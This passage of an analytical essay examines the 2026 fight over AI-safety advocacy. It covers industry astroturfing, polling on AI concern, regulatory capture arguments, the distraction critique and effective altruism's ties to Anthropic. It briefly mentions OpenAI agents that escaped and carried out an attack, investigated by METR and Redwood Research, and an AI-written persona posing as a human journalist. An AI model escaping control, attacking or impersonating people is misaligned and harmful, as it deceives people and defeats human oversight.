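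The industry's side also pays for messages, and has hidden more of them. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, ran a campaign that offered influencers sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz received one of the offers and described the campaign in WIRED in May 2026. According to Obsolete, an employee of the campaign's marketing agency said the aim was to shift the debate subtly.

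In April, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Calvin was suspicious because the email came from a generic address, offered only a written interview and contained loaded questions. He passed it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston found that AI had probably written both the email and most of the site.

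The site had almost no readers. People had shared its articles on X only four times, and about half of the engagement came from one man, Patrick Hynes, who runs a public relations firm. According to Tom's Hardware, Johnston inferred a chain of connections from this. One of the firm's clients is Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the super PAC's largest donors.

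In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore rightly calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial. They run from a website to a publicist, his client, its chief executive, a super PAC and a donor, and are no stronger evidence than the chains of jobs and grants that critics use against effective altruists. The link to Leading the Future is firmer because the group answered the accusation, saying that a third-party vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

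Lorenz and Johnston also connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be enemies. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them. It predicted an AI apocalypse within a year and posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". If the connection is right, this would be a clear case of astroturfing, in which an industry-funded group helped invent an extremist who made its opponents look dangerous.

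OpenAI says it has not funded or supported either group, and that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity. Many people in Washington don't accept the distinction. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy there, said congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. The more careful view is that neither Moskovitz's grants nor Brockman's $25 million proves control, but anyone who thinks Moskovitz's grants mean a nonprofit speaks for him should find Brockman's money at least as suspicious.

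### An analysis of the backlash

Johnston made a broader counter-charge in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, which appeared on 25 September 2026 in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project. Johnston argues that people tied to the industry drove much of the criticism of AI-safety advocates after Coxon's post, and that the accusation of a coordinated campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

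Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, or argued that existing liability laws made regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time but surged after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay on pacing.

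The most vocal accounts included people and organisations tied to Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the *All-In* podcast. Some had links to Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, two groups that oppose regulation. But Johnston also found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily. A few of these commentators were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype.

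The analysis shows that industry insiders were prominent in the backlash, but not how much of it they caused, because Johnston found the accounts by searching for the messages. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 accounts criticise AI-safety groups in September, and 30 of them belong to insiders who post far more often than the rest. A search for the most active critics might return 50 accounts, 25 of them insiders'. Half of the sample would then have industry ties, although 97% of all the critics had none.

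Johnston could answer that a few accounts with huge followings matter more than hundreds that nobody reads. That may be true, but testing it would require comparing the audience for the insiders' posts with the audience for all the criticism. The sorting may also contain mistakes, since AI tools helped with it and sarcasm is easy to misread. Simultaneous surges don't prove coordination either. Thousands of people had just read the same resignation post, and many would have reacted that week even if nobody had asked them to. Weiss-Blatt's map of the safety groups has the same weakness, because it too is based on collecting people who say similar things.

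Johnston also has a stake in the answer. Johnston's group, the Midas Project, campaigns against the conduct of AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. But Johnston concedes more about safety advocates than Sacks did about the industry, acknowledging that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

Most of the accounts tied to the industry posted under their own names. An investor who openly argues against regulation and a nonprofit that openly argues for it are both lobbying, not astroturfing. Both sides have organised campaigns, but it is harder to tell whether either has changed public opinion.

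### Polls from before the campaigns and beyond their reach

Sacks's figures comparing China and the United States match those of a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos on whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. When Ipsos asked the same question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT and more than a year before the pause letter, 78% of people in China and 35% in the United States agreed.

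The gap was therefore 43 percentage points before the big campaigns and 44 points after them. Americans became slightly more positive about AI during the years when, according to Sacks, propaganda was turning them against it. Some of the money he complains about was already flowing in 2021, but it went mainly to research and training, and few Americans had seen a campaign. People in France, Canada and the Netherlands were even less positive than Americans in that first survey.

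China is also a poor baseline. Ipsos surveys people there online, so its sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Chinese people have seen new technology arrive as incomes rose rapidly, and their government controls the news. The gap could reflect any of these.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

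| Year | More concerned than excited | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | No major public campaign |
| 2022 | 38% | ChatGPT had just come out |
| 2023 | 52% | GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement |
| 2024 | 51% | The fight over SB 1047 |
| 2025 | 50% | OpenAI's restructuring and the ban on state AI laws in dispute |

Concern rose by 14 points between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. The open letters of spring 2023 may have contributed, as Sacks could argue, but tens of millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months, and these polls can't separate the two effects. The next two years are a better test of his theory. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI commitments between 2024 and 2025, and new advocacy groups appeared, yet concern stayed where it was. If money produced the concern, more money should have increased it. The campaigns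 could have stopped concern from falling as people got used to AI, and the polls don't rule this out, but that is a much smaller claim than the one Sacks made.

In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries the same question. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, though hardly any of the campaigns' money or effort went to Italy, Brazil or Greece. The figure was only 16% in South Korea, which had hosted an international summit on AI safety the year before. How hard effective altruists campaigned in each country doesn't explain these differences.

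Fear of extinction, which is closer to the campaigns' message than concern about AI in general, was also common before the letters. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. ChatGPT was two months old, and people had been watching films about murderous machines for decades. A Politico poll reported by Forlini in September 2026 found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The two questions differ too much for the results to show a trend, but neither poll suggests that campaigners had to invent the fear.

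Experiments partly support the claim that such messages change individuals' minds. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophic risks than those who did not. But participants had no choice about what they read and answered questions soon afterwards. Outside an experiment, people scroll past most headlines, see others that contradict them, and forget what they read. Participants overall were also more worried about the immediate harms of AI than about catastrophe, which supports Adelstein's description of the public.

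The strongest evidence for the theory comes from the autumn of 2026. According to Johnston, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research found that the importance Americans attach to AI rose more in one week after Coxon's post than in the whole previous year. If a publicity firm did help with the launch, it took part in one of the fastest shifts in public attention to AI so far. But people can pay more attention to AI without changing their opinion of it. Someone may have thought for years that AI is dangerous and rarely mentioned it until it dominated the news. The campaigners seem to influence when people think about AI more than what they think about it.

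The administration's own campaign has not obviously done any better. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since officials began attacking effective altruism. The attacks may have backfired, but they came in the same weeks as Coxon's interviews and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, so hostility could have grown in spite of the attacks.

The claim that public fear drives policy is weaker still, at least in Washington. About half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, but Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. A burst of attention can move a legislator to act, as Hawley's letter shows, but he sent questions rather than introducing a bill.

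ControlAI's experience in Britain suggests that advocates have a more direct way to win politicians' support. Its staff got far more signatures by briefing politicians in person than its supporters did by emailing them.

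## Do the letters serve the AI companies or distract from present harms?

Some critics think that letters meant to restrain AI companies could help the largest ones, because politicians may respond with rules that only those companies can afford to follow. Others think talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers. More recently, critics including some AI-safety advocates have complained that effective altruists have become too close to the companies to oppose them.

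### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out. It does this by imposing fixed costs. Suppose safety tests, audits and lawyers cost every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $20 million.

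R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, explains how sincere campaigners can serve companies' interests. It uses a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, while the bootleggers wanted their legal competitors to close for the day. A politician could therefore please the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' moral reasons. R Street casts AI-safety advocates as the Baptists and the big AI companies as the bootleggers.

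The usual defence of the advocates doesn't answer this. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), a blogger from the rationalist community, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. Alexander also notes that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the danger to advertise their products. But companies could still profit from sincere warnings, as the bootleggers in Yandle's account profited from the Baptists' sincere campaigning.

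A better defence is that many proposals exempt small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover only very expensive systems that already earn large sums, so the leading companies would bear the costs. It could still hurt a rival just big enough to cross the threshold, or a company that publishes its models openly and so can't shut down other people's copies.

David Sacks used the capture argument against Amodei's plan of November 2026. Parts of the plan would probably suit Anthropic. The company already assesses its models' risks under its own policy, so compulsory assessments would force bigger changes on a rival that does less. But the plan would also have companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, which would slow whichever company is ahead, including Anthropic. The wait might still help the leaders if it kept every company in its current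 position. Calling the plan capture doesn't show which effect would be larger.

It also leaves out half of what capture means. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. By this definition, a rule that makes the public safer isn't capture, even if it also helps Anthropic. Wei and colleagues add that some companies make accusations of capture for their own benefit, and cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

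### What the companies asked for

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared weak rules, or none, more than strict rules that shut out competitors. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

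The experts said that influence worked through agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers think about (raised in 15 of the 17 interviews), direct advocacy (13), and influence over academic research (10). The sample is small. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which had taken money from Open Philanthropy and promoted reporting rules for the largest models, and a critic could say that such a researcher would naturally worry about weak regulation.

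The companies' later behaviour supports the experts. Sam Altman asked Congress to introduce government licensing in 2023, as Stigler would have predicted if the leading labs wanted heavy rules to keep rivals out. But a year later, when California legislators proposed a strict law that could have done this, OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic asked them to soften it. The industry's super PAC has since campaigned for light regulation and a federal law to override the states.

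The AI companies have shown more interest in mild rules. By October 2026 a draft federal bill had leaked from Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz found it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". A company that worries about AI risk might still prefer one national law for honest reasons. But the draft is better evidence of attempted regulatory capture than Amodei's public plan is, and it suggests that the danger is a law that is too weak.

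Companies might also capture regulators by supplying most of the technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 public comments about 40 proposed US rules and requests for information, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues found little sign of capture through comments alone. But comments are the most public channel, and a company that can meet a senator in private has less need to cite sources.

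### The argument from the left

Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who held off regulation by asking for more research. AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes. Kayser-Bril argues that this makes present harms look small and lets the executives claim that only they can control what they have built.

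Kayser-Bril uses the 2023 pause letter as an example of this industry strategy, but it fits the theory awkwardly. Although Elon Musk signed the letter and then started a competing company, the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google refused to sign.

Kayser-Bril's European example is stronger. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and then praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril writes that she pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months later. Yet the compromise reached in December 2023 kept binding duties for the most powerful models, and the Commission did not propose postponing the rules on hiring and credit until November 2025, more than two years after the speech. European executives who lobbied against the act complained about competitiveness, without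 needing to mention extinction.

The left and the right sometimes make almost the same accusation. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, an article for the left-leaning *Byline Times*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Sacks would agree, though he would want fewer rules, while AlgorithmWatch wants more.

### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, developed the best-known version of the distraction argument in a 2024 article for the journal *First Monday*. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to futures in which technology lets people outgrow human biology or spread through space.

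Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a hope of utopia, and that their ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say the same hope led people to found and fund companies that race to build artificial general intelligence. People who fear such a system and people who welcome it both treat it as the most important thing in the world, so both help direct money and talent towards it. Meanwhile, the companies take people's data, underpay workers and concentrate power. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose, because engineers can't properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything.

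The objection about testing doesn't depend on the history, and people who fear extinction often make it too. The historical argument is less persuasive, because an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. The bundle also groups people who want opposite policies. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, while many transhumanists want it to arrive sooner. Gebru and Torres can reply that both groups helped start the race, and Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI supports them. But the grant doesn't show that today's letters speed up the race.

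AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that AI companies might like the subject of superintelligence because worrying about it costs them nothing in the near term. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. A rule against discrimination, by contrast, costs money this year. This explains well why chief executives signed a sentence about extinction. It doesn't apply to the letters demanding a pause. A pause would cost the companies money immediately, and most of their leaders didn't sign those letters.

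Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object that longtermist arithmetic gives extinction so much weight that nothing in the present can ever outweigh it. They also point out that a fellow paid for by Open Philanthropy's programme joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led a series of forums on AI policy. That put someone from the programme close to the Senate's agenda. But the forums also had sessions on jobs, elections and privacy, so the example doesn't show that concern about catastrophe displaced those issues.

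*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps that each need evidence. One claim is that talk of extinction attracts investment and so distracts from present harms. Investment did rise, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if talk of extinction had increased investment, that would not necessarily have reduced attention to bias. The analysis also notes that OpenAI's agreements with its staff restricted discussion of all harms. If the company had wanted people to talk about extinction, it would probably not have silenced the employees most likely to do so.

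### The Zurich experiments

One step in the argument, that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, is easy to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

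They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

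The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
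| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised fears of catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they increased that concern. In the second, it fell by 0.42 points, a drop that came very close to statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the drop, but it had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

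Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Campaigners have found the same preference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction performed worst in every demographic group, so it would be a poor choice of subject for a company that wanted to distract the public.

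### Attention in parliaments

These results count against distraction only at the level of the individual. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a newspaper has a limited number of pages and a parliamentary committee a limited number of days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes, too, told the University of Zurich only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

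The evidence on whether existential risk distracted lawmakers from present harms is mixed. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI reached "tables in the White House and 10 Downing Street" in 2023, and that the editors of the journal *Nature* responded by asking people to stop talking about doomsday. A House of Lords committee also called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. President Biden's executive order, however, covered present harms, including discrimination and threats to privacy and workers, as well as the most powerful models.

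The critics' best evidence comes from Europe. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on time in 2025, while the Commission proposed delaying its rules for AI used in hiring and credit. One would expect this if fears of catastrophe had displaced concern about present harms. Another explanation is that more companies had a reason to ask for the delay, since only a few build the most powerful models but thousands use software to choose staff or assess borrowers.

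Researchers could test whether the letters diverted lawmakers' attention from present harms by counting hearings, staff and bills on each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023, and by comparing parliaments where extinction became a big topic with ones where it didn't. Without such a count, nobody can say how much attention the letters diverted.

### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

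Three of the largest donors to AI safety were among the earliest backers of Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues started in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn led its first big funding round, worth $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in 2022, and the administrators of the bankrupt FTX later sold that stake.

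People have kept moving between effective altruist groups and AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who built up Open Philanthropy's work on AI and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025. Joe Carlsmith followed that November, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes the new job as helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

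*Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization". That was closer to the truth in 2021 than it is now. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) reports that its largest private investors include venture capital firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which want a return on their money. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public since 19 November 2026.

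Amodei now denies any link to the movement. His denial may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of his outlook, because many others have dropped the name and kept doing the same work. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Links to the movement through money, jobs and friendships are easier to check than labels.

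Alexander's article contains one such connection, taken from *The New Yorker*. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley as the company's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might prevent an arms race by building a coalition of labs, which would eventually work with an international body. Nine years later Hedley's nonprofit helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei signed it. This is a closer tie between the letter's organisers and Anthropic than anything in the *Stanford Review*'s list. But Hedley proposed coordination four years before Anthropic existed, so the company's interests can't explain where the idea came from.

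### Shares and safety

Anthropic's stock-market listing made the problem of dependence much larger. Shultz writes that the company now employs many new millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists, or at least curious about the movement. Some plan to give away much of their wealth. If they had promised shares worth $10 billion to AI-safety charities, a long pause that cut the share price by 40% would cost those charities $4 billion. The charities would have a reason to hope Anthropic does well, even if their staff owned no shares.

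In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding rises and falls with the companies' share prices. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents. Coefficient Giving pays for much of Redwood's work and expects a wave of new donations from people who own shares in AI companies.

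In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and "too open to handing the future to AI". Williams wants people with humanist values to take the lead. The second charge is about beliefs rather than interests, since someone who would be happy for AI to run the world has little reason to oppose the labs, whether or not they own shares in them.

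The evidence for the second charge is thin. In a December follow-up, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams calls support for such a handover mainstream among effective altruists and cites another writer's estimate that 30–40% of the AI-safety community favours it. Amodei had rejected the idea the week before. Williams infers Amodei's real view from Amodei's writings and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The employees' letter that Amodei signed in July warned against people losing control, which seems inconsistent with wanting a handover.

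The charge that the letters serve AI companies' interests is more serious. Groups with effective altruist funding have repeatedly confronted OpenAI, which is some evidence against it. The Center for AI Safety sponsored a bill that OpenAI opposed, Encode fought OpenAI's restructuring, and Redwood's findings gave Congress material to use against the company. But most of the movement's ties are to Anthropic, so a better test is whether these groups treat Anthropic just as harshly. There is less evidence on that. Open Philanthropy's refusal in 2023 to explore a pause fits the charge, although it may have had other reasons. On the other side, Anthropic's leaked bill led to a public exchange between Amodei and Encode's Nathan Calvin.

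Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) extends the complaint to the movement's charity as a whole, saying that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. The largest funder's plans don't support this claim. It has promised more per year to the programmes GiveWell recommends, which mostly help people in poor countries, than it expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Jacobin's description fits the AI funding better, because so many of the grantees come from the effective altruist community.

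### The case for working inside

People who joined the labs to make them safer have an obvious answer to Williams, which is that the Right to Warn letter and *Pacing the Frontier* would not exist without them. The best example is the 37 people who used their position inside the companies to publicly support California's SB 1047 while their employers opposed it.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) also grants that Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy and that the company has probably made some of its competitors more careful. CA23 still thinks the strategy is deeply flawed. CA23 says Anthropic means to race ahead and then use its lead to do safety research, but that this lead will probably be less than a month.

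The letters show a limit to what insiders will do. Most of the people behind the Right to Warn letter had already left their companies, and those still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Alexander writes that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to promise silence. *Pacing the Frontier* had far more signatories who still worked at the labs, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within days. A job at a lab gives people knowledge and credibility, but those who confront their employer directly have often left first. Kokotajlo's case still partly supports the defence, because he could hardly have warned anyone about OpenAI's contracts if he had never worked there.

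### A tool and an enemy at once

The critics can't all be right about the same network, because they disagree about what the companies want.

| Accusation | What the companies want | What the advocates are |
|---|---|---|
| Donors manufacture fear to hold American AI back | To be left alone | Enemies of the companies |
| The letters lead to regulatory capture | Costly rules that shut out rivals | Useful allies, often sincere |
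| Extinction is a distraction | No rules on present harms | A source of frightening stories |
| The movement depends on the labs | To keep building | Friends with money at stake |

Sacks has made both of the first two accusations, a year apart. They are compatible if he separates Anthropic from the rest of the industry. A rule that cost Anthropic $1 billion and each of its competitors $2 billion would hurt American AI companies in general but improve Anthropic's position among them.

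The accusation of capture through strict rules is harder to combine with the accusation of distraction. A company that wants to avoid regulation takes a big risk by telling legislators that its product might kill everyone, because the legislators may believe it. Some did, and the results include SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The two accusations fit together better if the companies wanted a mild law of their own design instead of a stricter one.

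The criticism that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI labs to oppose them conflicts most directly with the Trump administration's claim that they are the force holding American AI back. Both could be true if the movement is split. Its funders and the people who work at Anthropic may be too close to the company, while groups such as PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do want to stop it.

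There is good evidence of such a split. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Torres makes a similar claim, but Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. He has also advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of the companies he criticises. His article and Williams's both appeared in AI Frontiers, which his centre launched in 2025.

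Critics who accept the split can no longer add up every group's money and staff and attribute the total to a single plan, as the largest estimates of the network's size encourage readers to do. But the parts are not completely separate. Tallinn owns shares in Anthropic and also funds campaigns for speed limits and off-switches. Anyone who takes his investment as proof that he serves the industry has to explain why he funds campaigns that would probably make those shares worth less if they succeeded.
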